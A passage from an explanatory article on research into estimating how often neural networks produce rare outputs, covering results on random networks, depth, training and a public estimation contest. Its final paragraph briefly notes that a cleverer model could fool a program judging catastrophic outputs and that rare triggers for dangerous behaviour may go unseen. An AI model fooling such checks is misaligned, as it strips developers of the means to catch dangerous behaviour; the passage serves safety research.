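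The method was especially good at rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, random sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a relative error below 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000, and it beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that. Earlier work by the Center, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, also found that methods using a network's internals can beat random sampling on rare outputs.

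These results show that we can learn about runs that have never happened without decoding any neurons. However, a network with random weights does nothing useful, and the method can ignore most of the ways large groups of neurons could vary together because such a network lacks structure. Training adds structure, so the variations it ignores may become the important ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps for this reason.

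Depth is a problem even for random networks. The Center has run a public contest to find better methods. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to the blogger jamesrahenry, and the second used 16 layers of 1,024, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by their width. This ratio is eight times smaller in the second phase than in the first, and slightly smaller still for Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. The comparison is rough because the designs differ, but it suggests that depth may be less of an obstacle than training.

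The Center hopes to deal with training by using a second program that would follow the process, detect structure as it enters the weights and build the explanation alongside the network. The computation this takes would be proportional to that of training. In 2025, the Center reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. In *AlgZoo*, the Center writes that matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough.

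Winer says the estimator also needs a precise definition of the outcome to avoid and a description of the inputs. A program that judges whether an output is catastrophic could make mistakes, or a cleverer model could easily fool it. Wu and colleagues drew their inputs from a bell curve with a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Developers have only large collections of examples, which may not include a rare trigger for dangerous behaviour.
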